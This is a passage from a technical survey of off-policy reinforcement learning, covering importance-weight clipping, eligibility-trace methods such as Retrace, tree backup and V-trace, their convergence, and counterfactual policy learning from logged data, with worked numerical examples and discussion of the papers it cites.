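Subtracting the average clipped weight from 1 is a better way to calculate the share of weight that clipping removes than adding up the removed weights. In logs of 50 trajectories with no weight above 10, the removed weights add up to zero, but 1 minus the average clipped weight is about 0.37 on average, which correctly indicates that some weight is missing. This estimate is noisy, with a standard error of about 0.25 with 50 trajectories, and it is valid only if the behaviour probabilities are correct.

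Vehtari et al. (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights and use it to stabilise them. A parameter of the fitted tail, k̂, is another diagnostic and indicates how quickly the estimate can be expected to converge. It can be reported with any of the estimates above, but it too can miss a tail that is missing from the log.

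## Eligibility traces for off-policy data

Clipping limits the weight of a logged trajectory, while temporal-difference learning replaces most of the trajectory's later rewards with an estimate of them. It learns the target policy's Q-function step by step, then estimates the policy's value by averaging Q at the starting state over the target policy's actions. The *eligibility trace* determines how much of the logged future each update uses. This choice matters more with off-policy data because each additional logged step introduces another importance ratio.

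### Temporal-difference learning

Suppose an analyst guesses that the ten-step example earns 0.5 for each remaining decision, so the guess at the start is 5. The first decision then earns 1, and the guess for the other nine is 4.5, which suggests that the starting guess should have been 5.5. The gap is the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error:

δ = r + γ × V(s′) − V(s) = 1 + 4.5 − 5 = 0.5,

where V is the current estimate of each state's value, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, here 1. The method moves the old guess a fraction α of the way towards the new one. With a step size α of 0.1, the guess becomes 5.05. Correcting one estimate with another is called *bootstrapping*.

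A one-step update contains the noise of only one reward, but information travels slowly. If only the tenth decision earned anything, the estimate at the first decision would not change until the tenth pass through the log. An update can instead add up several logged rewards before it bootstraps. The *λ-return* averages the results for every possible number of rewards, n, with weights (1 − λ) × λⁿ⁻¹, and it can be written as a sum of TD errors:

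V(sₜ) + δₜ + γλ × δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² × δₜ₊₂ + …

Setting λ to 0 gives the one-step update, and setting it to 1 gives the full return. With λ = 0.9 and no discounting, a TD error ten steps later is weighted by 35%.

Computing the λ-return requires rewards that have not arrived yet. Eligibility traces avoid this by using each new TD error to update the state-action pairs already visited. Each pair has a trace, which is set to 1 when the process visits the pair and shrinks by a factor of γλ at every later step. The TD error updates each pair in proportion to its trace. Both methods produce the same total change over a trajectory if the estimates stay fixed until the end.

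### Importance ratios in the trace

A one-step update of a Q-function needs no importance ratio. Q(s, a) takes the logged action as given, and the analyst can average the next state's Q-values over the target policy's probabilities. Longer traces bring in later actions that the behaviour policy chose. Precup and colleagues point out that ordinary traces therefore give wrong answers, and they correct them by including the ratios. Their algorithm takes three steps after each decision:

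1. Multiply every trace by γ × λ × ρₜ. If the current pair has not occurred before in this trajectory, set its trace to 1.
2. Compute δₜ = rₜ + γ × ρₜ₊₁ × Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ).
3. Add α × trace × δₜ to the Q-value of every pair.

Take the familiar three-decision trajectory, which contains the first action, then the second, then the first. Let Q be 0.5 per remaining decision, so that it is 1.5, 1 and 0.5 at the three decisions, and let γ and λ be 1. The trace of the opening pair is 1, then 0.4, then 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64. The TD errors are 1 + 0.4 × 1 − 1.5 = −0.1, then 0 + 1.6 × 0.5 − 1 = −0.2, then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The new estimate for the opening pair is

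1.5 − 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 1.64.

The guesses cancel and leave 1 + 0.64 × 1, which is the per-decision importance sampling estimate. Precup and colleagues show that this happens whenever λ is 1, the updates are applied only at the end of the trajectory, and the step size is 1 divided by the number of updates so far.

With λ below 1, the algorithm uses its current estimates of Q. It still provably converges to the correct Q-function for any λ that does not depend on the action, provided that Q is a table with one entry per state-action pair, the updates wait until the end of each trajectory and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. In the ten-step example, the second moment of the trace stays bounded as the horizon grows if λ is below about 0.857, the same limit that applied to the discount factor under per-decision weighting.

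Sampling the next action in step 2 adds avoidable noise. Even with the exact Q-function, the term ρ × Q at the first decision of the ten-step example is either 1.6 × 8.2 = 13.1 or 0.4 × 7.2 = 2.9, with an average of 8 and a variance of about 26. Averaging Q over the target policy's probabilities instead always gives 8.

### Tree backup

Precup and colleagues' other algorithm, *tree backup*, uses no behaviour probabilities. At each decision, it averages the newly calculated value of the logged action and the old Q-values of the other actions, weighting each by the target policy's probability of taking that action.

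The calculation works backwards through the three-decision trajectory. The last decision took the first action and earned 1. The old estimate for the other action is 0.5, so that state is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The middle decision took the second action and earned 0, so its new estimate is 0 + 0.9 = 0.9. The old estimate for the first action there is 1, so that state is worth 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.98. The opening decision earned 1, so its new estimate is 1 + 0.98 = 1.98.

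The version of tree backup with traces multiplies each trace by γ × λ × π(aₜ | sₜ) and averages over next actions in the TD error. The update doesn't use the behaviour policy b, so b may be unknown, change over time or depend on the history. Precup and colleagues prove that the method converges as long as the data keep visiting every state-action pair. They also suggest using importance-sampling ratios in states where b is known and tree backup elsewhere, but did not test the combination.

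Tree backup shortens the trace even when the behavior and target policies are the same. If the 80/20 target policy had generated the log, the trace would shrink on average to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 of its size per step, and to about 2% after ten steps.

### The 2000 experiment

Precup and colleagues tested the estimators on 100 randomly generated problems, each with 100 ordinary states and one final state. Each state offered two actions, and each action led to one of four randomly chosen next states. Rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1 and were not discounted. The target policy chose between the two actions with probabilities of 80% and 20%, while one set of logs came from a 50/50 policy and the other from a 20/80 policy. They measured the mean squared error over the 200 state-action pairs, excluding pairs that the log had not yet visited, after up to 1,000 trajectories.

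- Ordinary importance sampling was slow and noisy, and weighted importance sampling was much better.
- Per-decision importance sampling was fairly efficient in the long run with the 50/50 logs, but slow with the 20/80 logs.
- Weighted per-decision importance sampling did rather poorly with both, which surprised them, although it beat the unweighted version on the 20/80 logs.
- Tree backup had the lowest error at medium and large numbers of trajectories. Weighted importance sampling beat it slightly when there were few.

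The poor result for weighted per-decision importance sampling may come from its formula. Precup and colleagues divide by one sum of the weights over all trajectories and steps, whereas the form described earlier normalises each step separately. Their version therefore estimates the reward per step instead of the total. For the first action at the first decision of the ten-step example, it converges to 0.82, but the true value is 8.2. If the experiment used the formula as printed, its result is weak evidence about the method.

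In the experiment, Precup and colleagues also modified tree backup by dividing the traces at each step by the target policy's largest action probability, to keep them from fading too fast. This changes the two factors in the ten-step example from 0.8 and 0.2 to 1 and 0.25. Their convergence proof does not cover the change, because it amounts to using a λ above 1, but the theory in the next part shows that it was safe in both sets of logs.

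### One update with different coefficients

In 2016, Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning*, put the existing methods into a common form. Each one changes Q(s₁, a₁) by the average, under the behaviour policy, of

δ₁ + γ × c₂ × δ₂ + γ² × c₂ × c₃ × δ₃ + …,

where δₜ = rₜ + γ × Σₐ π(a | sₜ₊₁) × Q(sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(sₜ, aₜ). The methods differ only in the coefficient c, which multiplies the trace at each step. Full importance sampling uses c = ρ, tree backup uses λ × π(a | s), and a method called Q^π(λ) uses the constant λ. Munos and colleagues add *Retrace*, which uses λ × min(1, ρ).

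The correct Q-function is a fixed point of this update for any choice of coefficients. When the Q-values are correct, each TD error has mean zero given everything up to the logged action, and multiplying it by a coefficient keeps the mean at zero. Capping a ratio in the trace therefore causes no lasting bias in a table of Q-values, unlike capping the weight on a return. The coefficients do determine whether repeated updates converge to the fixed point.

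To see when they do, consider how errors in the current Q pass into the next one. The new error at a pair is a weighted sum of the old errors at later pairs. For action a in a later state, the weight is proportional to

π(a | s) − b(a | s) × c(a, s).

In an off-policy trace update, the expected weight on the Q-value of action a in a later state is proportional to π(a) − b(a)c(a), where π is the target policy, b is the behavior policy, and c is the trace coefficient. The first term comes from averaging that state's Q-values over the target policy, and the second comes from the TD error that the trace adds one step later. If c lies between 0 and ρ = π / b, no weight is negative. Munos and colleagues show that the weights then add up to at most γ, so each expected update reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, however different the two policies are.

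In the ten-step example, Retrace with λ = 1 gives weights proportional to 0.8 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.3 for the first action and 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0 for the second. A constant coefficient of 1 gives 0.3 and −0.3, so errors of opposite sign at the two actions reinforce each other. Q^π(λ) is guaranteed to converge only if λ is below (1 − γ) / (γ × ε), where ε is the largest total absolute difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. In the example ε is 0.6, so if it ran forever with γ = 0.99, the guarantee would require λ below 0.017.

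The same condition explains why the modified tree backup was safe in the 2000 experiment. Its coefficient, π(a | s) divided by the largest π, stays at or below the ratio as long as the behaviour policy never takes an action with probability above the largest π. In that experiment the largest π was 0.8, and no logging probability exceeded it. A nearly deterministic behaviour policy would break the condition.

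### What the shorter traces leave out

The next table shows the results of applying the update to the ten-step example with λ = 1, starting from Q-values of zero and keeping separate Q-values for each step. The true value is 8. The estimates come from repeated passes over an unlimited log. The variance is for one trajectory's first update to the initial state-action pair, without reward noise.

| Method | Average trace after ten steps | Variance of one update | Estimate after 1 pass | 3 passes | 5 passes |
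|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ratios | 1 | 186 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Retrace | 0.028 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 6.4 | 7.8 |
| Tree backup | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| One-step | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

Retrace keeps the trace intact when the logged action is the first one and multiplies it by 0.4 when it is the second. The average factor is therefore 0.7 per step, which leaves an average trace of 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028 after ten steps. Tree backup's average factor is 0.5. Both methods eventually reach 8, but they learn about the tenth decision almost entirely through the Q-values of the steps in between, rather than directly from the tenth reward.

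Short traces are harmless if the Q-values are right, but they bias the estimate if the state lacks the information needed to get the Q-values right. In the earlier variation on the example, where the last reward depends on the first action, full ratios give the true value of 0.8. Retrace converges to 0.512 and tree backup to 0.501, both close to the behaviour policy's 0.5. Convergence to the correct Q-function assumes a Markov state, and short traces do little to correct the error when that assumption fails.

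Munos and colleagues tested the methods during training, when the target policy keeps changing. Their agent learned 60 Atari games by replaying short sequences of play generated by older versions of its policy. Early on, Retrace and tree backup both learned far faster than one-step Q-learning. Retrace had the best score on 30 games and tree backup on 15. Short sequences favor methods that cut the trace, because those methods then lose little distant information.

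### The link to the doubly robust estimator

With full ratios and λ = 1, the common update applies the doubly robust recursion to every decision after the first. In the three-decision trajectory, the TD errors with averaged next values are 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, and the traces are 1, 0.4 and 0.64. The opening pair's new estimate is 1.5 + 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.32 = 2.12. The doubly robust recursion gave 1.12 for the last two decisions, and adding the opening reward of 1 gives the same 2.12. Retrace replaces each ratio in the recursion with min(1, ρ), which gives an estimate of 2.0 here.

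The doubly robust estimator takes a Q-function fitted to separate data and corrects it once, while trace methods feed the corrected values back into Q and repeat. After many passes with short traces, the result is essentially the direct method, which has low variance but depends on the model.

De Asis, Graves and Sutton also describe the averaged next values as control variates, in *Value-Aware Importance Weighting for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They then ask whether the ratio itself can be less noisy. Their weight for an action a is

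1 + (Q(a) − E_b(Q)) × (E_π(Q) − E_b(Q)) / Var_b(Q),

which has the lowest variance of all weights that average 1 and give the right expected Q-value. With two actions of different value it equals the ordinary ratio, so it does not help in the ten-step example.

Suppose instead that three actions have Q-values of 1, 1 and 0, the behaviour policy is uniform, and the target probabilities are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The ordinary ratios are 2.1, 0.3 and 0.6, with a variance of 0.62. The new weights are 1.2, 1.2 and 0.6, with a variance of only 0.08, because the two actions with equal Q-values get the same weight. Over ten such decisions, the second moment of the product of the new weights is 2.2, compared with 125 for the ordinary ratios.

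The weights are correct only for the Q-values used to compute them. If those Q-values are wrong, using the weights to correct a sequence of rewards introduces bias. Some weights can be negative, and De Asis and colleagues do not know whether the multi-step update always converges.

### V-trace

Retrace needs a Q-function, but many training systems learn only a value for each state. *V-trace*, which Espeholt and colleagues introduced in *IMPALA* (2018), works with state values. In IMPALA, many *actors* collect trajectories and send them to a central *learner*. The learner has usually updated the policy several times before a trajectory arrives, so the data are slightly off-policy (*Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2020).

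V-trace updates the value of state s₁ towards

V(s₁) + ρ̂₁ × δ₁ + γ × c₁ × ρ̂₂ × δ₂ + γ² × c₁ × c₂ × ρ̂₃ × δ₃ + …,

where δₜ = rₜ + γ × V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), and ρ̂ₜ and cₜ are the importance ratio capped at two separate thresholds, ρ̄ and c̄. Here even the first TD error needs a ratio, because the value of a state averages over the actions that the target policy would take there and the log contains the behaviour policy's choice.

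The cap c̄ on the trace works as in Retrace. It affects speed and variance but not the answer. The cap ρ̄ on the TD error changes the answer, because a capped ratio no longer turns the behaviour policy's action probabilities into the target's. V-trace then converges to the value of a policy that takes each action with probability proportional to

min(ρ̄ × b(a | s), π(a | s)).

In the ten-step example with ρ̄ = 1, these numbers are 0.5 and 0.2. V-trace therefore evaluates a policy that takes the first action with probability 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.714, and the estimate is 7.14 instead of 8. A cap of 1.2 gives 7.5, a cap of 1.6 or more gives 8, and a cap of 0.4 or less gives 5, the value of the behaviour policy.

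Bootstrapping makes this bias much smaller than in clipped importance sampling. Per-decision weighting with every ratio capped at 1 would converge to 1.6 in the same example, because the missing weight compounds over ten steps. By contrast, V-trace effectively rescales the capped probabilities to sum to 1 at every step.

The bias is still large when the policies differ a lot. If the log comes from a 20/80 policy, a cap of 1 makes V-trace evaluate a 50/50 policy and gives an estimate of 5. For this reason, the researcher Sherwin Chen's notes describe V-trace as unsuitable for data far from the target policy. IMPALA's actors lag only a little behind the learner, so their ratios should mostly be near 1. V-trace reduces to the ordinary multi-step update if the policies are identical and c̄ is at least 1, according to the lecture slides *NPFL122, Lecture 9*.

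On a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks, IMPALA reached 49.4% of human performance, compared with 23.8% for agents based on the earlier A3C method. That comparison covers the whole system, including its distributed computing, so it does not isolate the effect of V-trace. Goodall and colleagues use a similar pair of caps in their modified PPO and also use λ to control the trace.

### Traces that depend on the whole past

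Retrace caps each importance ratio at 1 separately. After a ratio of 0.4, it cuts the trace to 0.4, and a later ratio of 1.6 cannot raise it, even though the product of the two, 0.64, would cause no variance problem.

Daley, White and colleagues show how cutting traces can lose useful information in *Trajectory-Aware Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In their Tightrope problem, an agent must take the right action n times in a row to earn a reward, and any wrong action ends the attempt. The behaviour policy picks between two actions at random, while the target policy takes the action with the higher Q-value 90% of the time. If the Q-values favour the wrong action in three of ten states, a successful attempt has a full importance weight of 1.8⁷ × 0.2³ ≈ 0.49. Retrace gives the first action a trace of only 0.2³ = 0.008. The full weight was already below 1, so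 cutting it further had no benefit.

A simple alternative multiplies all the ratios and caps only the product, as in Ionides's truncated importance sampling. In the ten-step example its average trace after ten steps is 0.29 with a cap of 1, ten times Retrace's. In *Improving the Efficiency of Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning by Accounting for Past Decisions* (2021), Daley and Amato claimed that any trace between zero and the full product converges. The 2023 paper shows that this is not enough. If βₜ is the trace at step t, the proof needs

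βₜ ≤ βₜ₋₁ × ρₜ

at every step. Otherwise the update gives some Q-values a negative weight, which is the problem that arose earlier for coefficients above the ratio. Truncated products can break the condition in the ten-step example. If the log contains the first action twice and then the second, the products are 1.6, 2.56 and 1.024, so the capped trace is 1 throughout. The condition allows at most 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 at the third step.

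Daley and colleagues use a one-state counterexample, with a 60/40 target policy, a 50/50 behaviour policy and a discount factor of 0.94, to show that one pass can increase the largest error. They describe this as divergence, but after that pass both actions have the same error and every later pass shrinks it, so repeated passes with exact averages converge in this problem. The counterexample does not show whether repeated passes can diverge in larger problems.

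Two methods keep the trace long while satisfying the condition. *Recursive Retrace*, which Munos and colleagues proposed without a full proof, uses βₜ = λ × min(1, βₜ₋₁ × ρₜ). *Recency-bounded importance sampling*, from Daley and colleagues, uses βₜ = min(λᵗ, βₜ₋₁ × ρₜ). With λ = 1 they are identical, and their average trace at the end of the ten-step example is 0.18, more than six times Retrace's. The trace never exceeds 1, so its variance is bounded.

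Daley and colleagues compared four methods on a 5 × 5 grid where an early choice determines whether the path to the goal is short or long. Over 1,000 runs, recency-bounded importance sampling had the best peak performance, and three other grid layouts gave similar results. Truncated products performed very poorly as λ approached 1. No method did best at λ = 1, so some decay helped even the methods that already limit the trace. Long traces should help most on problems like these small grids with one critical choice.

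*MINT* (2026) simplifies the trace by making it either fully on or fully off. When the Q-function is correct, TD errors at different steps are uncorrelated, so the variance of an update depends on how long its trace is expected to stay on. The analysis does not cover errors in a learned Q-function or prove that MINT has lower variance than Retrace.

### How quickly the estimates settle

Convergence guarantees do not say how much data a method needs. Chen and Maguluri survey the theory that does in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026). They treat temporal-difference methods as noisy versions of an update that shrinks the error on average. With a constant, small step size α, the mean squared error after k updates is at most

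C₁ × (1 − C₂ × α)ᵏ + C₃ × α,

where the three constants depend on the problem. The first term is what remains of the error in the starting guess, and it fades geometrically. The second comes from noise and never fades. Halving the step size halves the second term but roughly doubles the number of updates needed to remove the first.

A step size that shrinks like 1/k sends both terms to zero at a rate of 1/k if its initial scale is large enough. Otherwise, convergence can be arbitrarily slow. Shrinking the step size more slowly gives a slower rate but is less sensitive to tuning. Successive steps of a trajectory are also correlated, which multiplies the noise term by a factor of order log(1/α).

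The trace coefficients affect both sides of this trade-off. According to Munos and colleagues, one exact pass multiplies the error by 1 − (1 − γ) × S, where S is the expected sum of the discounted traces. If the example ran forever with γ = 0.99 and λ = 1, cutting the error tenfold would take about 230 passes with one-step updates, 115 with tree backup and 70 with Retrace. Full ratios would take only one pass, but its variance would be infinite, since the squared discounted trace grows on average by a factor of 0.99² × 1.36 ≈ 1.33 per step.

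Chen and Maguluri write that methods which modify the ratios reduce variance but introduce bias in the limit. That is true of V-trace when its ρ̄ cap binds, but Retrace and tree backup have the correct fixed point when Q is a table. Chen and Maguluri also stress that the best amount of bootstrapping is an open problem. Because the theory gives upper bounds on the error for each λ but no matching lower bounds, it cannot show that one λ is better than another.

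### Gradient methods

Everything above assumes a table of Q-values. If a function that generalises between states, such as a neural network, replaces the table, bootstrapping with off-policy data can make the estimates grow without limit, even when every coefficient is in the safe range. Researchers call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the *deadly triad*.

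*Gradient temporal-difference methods* avoid it by minimising a fixed measure of error. Ordinary temporal-difference learning does not descend any fixed objective, because it treats the bootstrapped target as a constant even though the target changes with the parameters being learned. A natural objective is the squared average TD error in each state. Estimating that square from single samples causes the same bias as in DualDICE, and the solution is again to replace the square with a second function.

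Elelimy, Daley and colleagues extended this objective to λ-returns for neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (2025). They derived some versions that learn from stored sequences and others that use traces and update at every step. In simulated robot tasks, replacing the value learning in PPO with their method gave clearly higher returns on two robots and similar returns on two others. Their trace version beat two other methods on all five small video games in a test set.

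These results provide little evidence about importance-weighted traces, because the experiments avoid them. The PPO version trains on fresh trajectories from the current policy, and Elelimy and colleagues warn that importance ratios can add enough variance to hurt performance. The trace version uses an older rule that resets the trace to zero whenever the agent takes an action other than the one with the highest Q-value. Elelimy and colleagues also have no convergence proof for their best-performing variants with neural networks.

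*Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves convergence for TDC, a gradient method that adds a correction to the ordinary update, with eligibility traces and importance ratios. Earlier proofs covered only versions that force the estimates back into a bounded region. Convergence is hard to prove because the trace becomes part of the process. Even with a finite number of states, the trace can take a continuous range of values, and the ratios can make it arbitrarily large. In the ten-step setting with λ = 1, each consecutive choice of the first action multiplies the trace by 1.6. The proof assumes finite sets of states and actions.

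## Counterfactual learning from logged data

The estimators so far evaluate a policy chosen in advance. *Counterfactual learning* uses the same estimates to choose the policy, and noise then tends to make the chosen policy look better than it is. Suppose 100 candidate policies have the same true value, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.23, as for weighted importance sampling in the ten-step example with 1,000 trajectories. Each estimate is nearly unbiased, but the highest of the 100 exceeds the true value by about 0.6 on average, because picking the highest estimate favors large positive errors.

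Unequal noise makes this worse. If half of the candidates had a standard error of 0.1 and the other half 1, the candidate with the highest estimate would almost always come from the noisy half. In off-policy data, the noisiest estimates usually belong to the policies that differ most from the logging policy, so a search without safeguards tends to select policies that are hard to evaluate from the log.

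### Two confidence intervals for advertising

In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) studied the system that places advertisements on Bing's search pages. An advertisement appears above the search results only if its score exceeds a threshold called the reserve. For five weeks they multiplied the reserves on each page by a random number with a mean of 1, which fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases, and recorded 22 million pages. They could then estimate the effect of other reserves by weighting each page by the multiplier's probability under a new distribution divided by its probability under the logged one.

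As a check, a separate share of the traffic ran with reserves about 18% lower, and the measurements closely matched the estimates. The randomisation slightly increased the number of advertisements above the search results but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

They trimmed the weights, dropping every page whose weight exceeded a threshold, and found that the fifth-largest weight in the log worked well as the threshold. As with clipping, the share of weight removed limits how much value can be missing, which leads to two intervals:

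- The *outer* interval covers the sampling error of the trimmed estimate. If it is wide, the analyst needs more data of the same kind.
- The *inner* interval runs from the trimmed value up to the most that the dropped part could add. If it is wide, the logging policy has explored too little, and the analyst should change how the data are collected.

In the ten-step example, trimming at 10 removes 37.6% of the weight and gives an average estimate of 4.51. Returns cannot exceed 10, so the inner interval runs from 4.51 to 8.27 and contains the true value of 8. Increasing the number of trajectories from 1,000 to a million reduces the sampling error of the trimmed estimate from about ±0.7 to ±0.02, but the inner interval stays the same unless the threshold or the behaviour policy changes.

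To learn a policy, Bottou and colleagues maximise the trimmed estimate, which is the lower end of the inner interval. Outcomes in situations that the log barely covers then add nothing to a policy's estimate. The upper end shows which policies might be better and are worth exploring in the next round of data collection.

An ordinary confidence interval is too narrow for a policy that an optimiser has picked, because it only holds for a policy fixed beforehand. With 100 candidates, a simple remedy is to use a 99.95% interval for each one, which guarantees at least 95% confidence that all 100 intervals hold together. Each interval then extends 3.48 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. With infinitely many candidates, the correction depends on how flexible the family of policies is.

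They used this approach to tune the advertising auction using 12 million pages. For each group of similar queries, they chose a reserve multiplier and an exponent that controls how strongly predicted click rates affect an advertisement's rank. Simulating users with the click model would have been circular, since the exponent is meant to compensate for that model's errors.

### Penalising the standard error

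Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, build the uncertainty into the objective. They work with losses between −1, the best, and 0, the worst, and choose the policy that minimises

clipped estimate of the loss + λ × √(estimated variance / n),

where the estimated variance is that of the clipped weighted losses and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If one policy has an estimated loss of −0.60 with a standard error of 0.02 and another has −0.65 with 0.10, then λ = 1 gives −0.58 and −0.55, and the first policy wins.

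The objective comes from a bound. With probability 1 − δ, every policy in the family satisfies

true loss ≤ clipped estimate + √(18 × Var × Q / n) + 15 × M × Q / (n − 1),

where M is the cap on the weights and Q = log(10 × N / δ). N is a covering number, roughly the number of meaningfully different policies in the family. The proof combines two facts. Clipping a loss that is never positive can only make it look worse, so the bias is on the safe side. And because clipped losses are bounded, an empirical Bernstein inequality applies, which uses the measured variance instead of the worst case.

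The bound is too loose to use as a guarantee in small samples. Even for a single policy, with M = 10, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.80, which is most of the range of the loss. Swaminathan and Joachims use the bound to justify the form of the penalty, and they choose λ and M on held-out data.

Their algorithm, POEM, applies the objective to policies that choose each output with probability proportional to the exponential of a linear score. They tested it on four data sets in which each item can have several labels. The logging policy was a classifier trained on 5% of the data, and the log recorded how many of its labels were wrong but not which ones. On the TMC data set, the average number of wrong labels per item was 3.445 for the logging policy, 2.808 after minimising the clipped estimate alone and 2.197 with the penalty. On the LYRL data set, it was 0.921 without the penalty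 and 0.918 with it.

POEM was significantly better than the unpenalised objective on all four data sets with both optimisers, but the optimiser sometimes mattered more than the penalty. On the Scene data, the unpenalised objective gave 1.193 with one optimiser and 1.519 with the other, while POEM gave 1.168 and 1.143, respectively. When the logging policy was almost deterministic, POEM could only match the policy's most likely choices.

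### Propensity overfitting

*The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) describes a second problem, *propensity overfitting*, which appears when the family of policies is flexible. Suppose the candidates in the ten-step example are the 1,024 fixed plans, each prescribing one action for every step. Under the 50/50 behaviour policy, a logged trajectory has a weight of 1,024 if it matches the plan being evaluated and zero otherwise.

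If one trajectory in a log of 50 chose the first action eight times, importance sampling estimates the value of the plan that copies it as 1,024 × 8 / 50 ≈ 164, although no plan can earn more than 10. The best plan, which always takes the first action, does not appear in 95% of such logs, and its estimate is then 0.

Suppose the data instead record losses, with a loss of 1 each time a plan takes the second action. Any plan that matches no logged trajectory then has an estimated loss of zero, the best possible score. At least 974 of the 1,024 plans get this score, and in 95% of logs they include the worst plan, which always takes the second action and has a true loss of 10. Its estimated variance is also zero, so the penalty in POEM does not discourage choosing it. Shifting the losses so that none is positive removes the incentive to avoid the logged data but creates an incentive to match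 as much of it as possible, as in the first case.

In both cases the optimiser changes the estimate by changing the sum of the weights, whatever the losses are. The self-normalised estimate removes this effect by dividing by that sum. A plan that copies a logged trajectory then gets that trajectory's own loss, and a plan that matches nothing gets 0/0 instead of a perfect score. Adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the estimate, so it no longer affects which policy is chosen.

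Swaminathan and Joachims tested a self-normalised version, Norm-POEM, on the same data sets. The correct average weight is 1. With clipping and the variance penalty but no normalisation, the learned policies had average weights between 0.00 and 0.27 when losses were non-negative, and between 1.23 and 5.35 when they were non-positive. Norm-POEM's averages were between 0.82 and 0.98. The table shows the average number of wrong labels on test data.

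| Method | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 1.511 | 5.577 | 3.442 | 1.459 |
| POEM, non-negative losses | 2.059 | 5.441 | 17.305 | 2.399 |
| POEM, non-positive losses | 1.200 | 4.520 | 2.152 | 0.914 |
| Self-normalised, no penalty | 1.072 | 3.905 | 3.609 | 0.806 |
| Self-normalised with penalty (Norm-POEM) | 1.045 | 3.876 | 2.072 | 0.799 |
| Classifier trained on all the correct labels | 0.657 | 2.830 | 1.187 | 0.222 |

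TMC has 22 possible labels, so 17.3 wrong labels is worse than random guessing.

Self-normalisation does not prevent ordinary overfitting to lucky outcomes. In the noisy version of the ten-step example, a plan that copies one logged trajectory gets that trajectory's noisy return as its estimate. With 50 trajectories, the plan with the highest estimate has an estimated value of about 13 on average and a true value of about 6.6. Norm-POEM's penalty would not help here, because its variance formula adds up squared differences between each loss and the estimate, and with a single matching trajectory the difference is zero. The linear policies in the experiments are much less flexible than the set of all plans, which limits this overfitting.

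Normalising also makes training harder, because the objective becomes a ratio instead of a sum over records that can be processed in small batches. Jeunen and Gupta cite a result by Joachims and colleagues that minimising the self-normalised estimate is equivalent to minimising the inverse propensity scoring estimate with a particular baseline subtracted from the losses. With the baseline fixed, the objective is a sum again. Training then raises the probability of actions in records with losses below the baseline and lowers it for those above, so neither copying nor avoiding the whole log is rewarded.

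### The dispute over the variance penalty

The self-normalised rows of the table give mixed evidence on whether the variance penalty is needed. On TMC, the method did worse than the logging policy without the penalty, and adding it cut the loss from 3.609 to 2.072. On the other three data sets, the penalty changed the loss by at most 0.03.

*Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (London and Sandler, 2018) replaces the variance with the distance from the logging policy. It uses a *PAC-Bayesian* bound, which applies to a probability distribution over policies instead of a single policy. The analyst fixes a prior distribution before seeing the data and chooses a posterior distribution afterwards. The bound on the true loss grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior and the prior.

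London and Sandler centre the prior on the logging policy's parameters, μ₀. For policies like POEM's, the divergence then gives a simple penalty, λ × ‖μ − μ₀‖², where μ holds the new policy's parameters. Ordinary regularisation penalises ‖μ‖², which pulls the policy towards random choice. They clip the denominator of the weight in the proof, as in π / max(b, τ), because this keeps the estimate linear in the policy.

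The methods were tested on two image-classification tasks, with a logging policy trained on 1,000 correctly labelled images. The table shows the learned policy's average probability of choosing the right label.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST (10 labels) | CIFAR-100 (100 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.512 | 0.377 |
| Clipped estimate, ordinary regularisation | 0.778 | 0.348 |
| POEM | 0.806 | 0.334 |
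| Clipped estimate, distance penalty | 0.796 | 0.555 |
| Weighted log-likelihood, distance penalty | 0.798 | 0.614 |

On Fashion-MNIST, POEM and the two methods with the distance penalty did not differ significantly. On CIFAR-100, POEM did worse than the logging policy. The comparison somewhat favours the distance penalty, which uses the parameters of a policy trained on correct labels. When the logging policy was worse than random choice, the distance penalty did worse than ordinary regularisation. Estimating μ₀ from the logged actions worked nearly as well as knowing it.

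Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini, in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* (2023), add a small constant η to the denominator of each weight, giving π / (b + η), and pick the policy with the highest estimate, without a separate penalty. They argue that the errors of importance weighting are asymmetric. With non-negative rewards, one rare record can push an estimate far above the true value, but no record can push it below zero. Only overestimates mislead a search for the highest estimate, so those are the errors the method needs to control.

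For rewards between 0 and 1 and K candidate policies, no policy's estimate exceeds its true value by more than log(K / δ) / (2ηn), with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 records, η = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.10, however rare some of the logged actions are. But the method underestimates policies that rely on rare actions. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the log covers the best policy, whereas earlier guarantees required the log to cover every action.

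Logarithmic smoothing also underestimates values by design. *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) derives a single bound that applies to the common ways of shrinking weights, and in its experiments the standard ones were competitive with newer proposals. All of these methods lower a policy's estimated value when it chooses actions that are rare in the log. Penalizing the measured variance seems the least dependable of them, because that variance can be zero where there are no data.

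### Very large action sets

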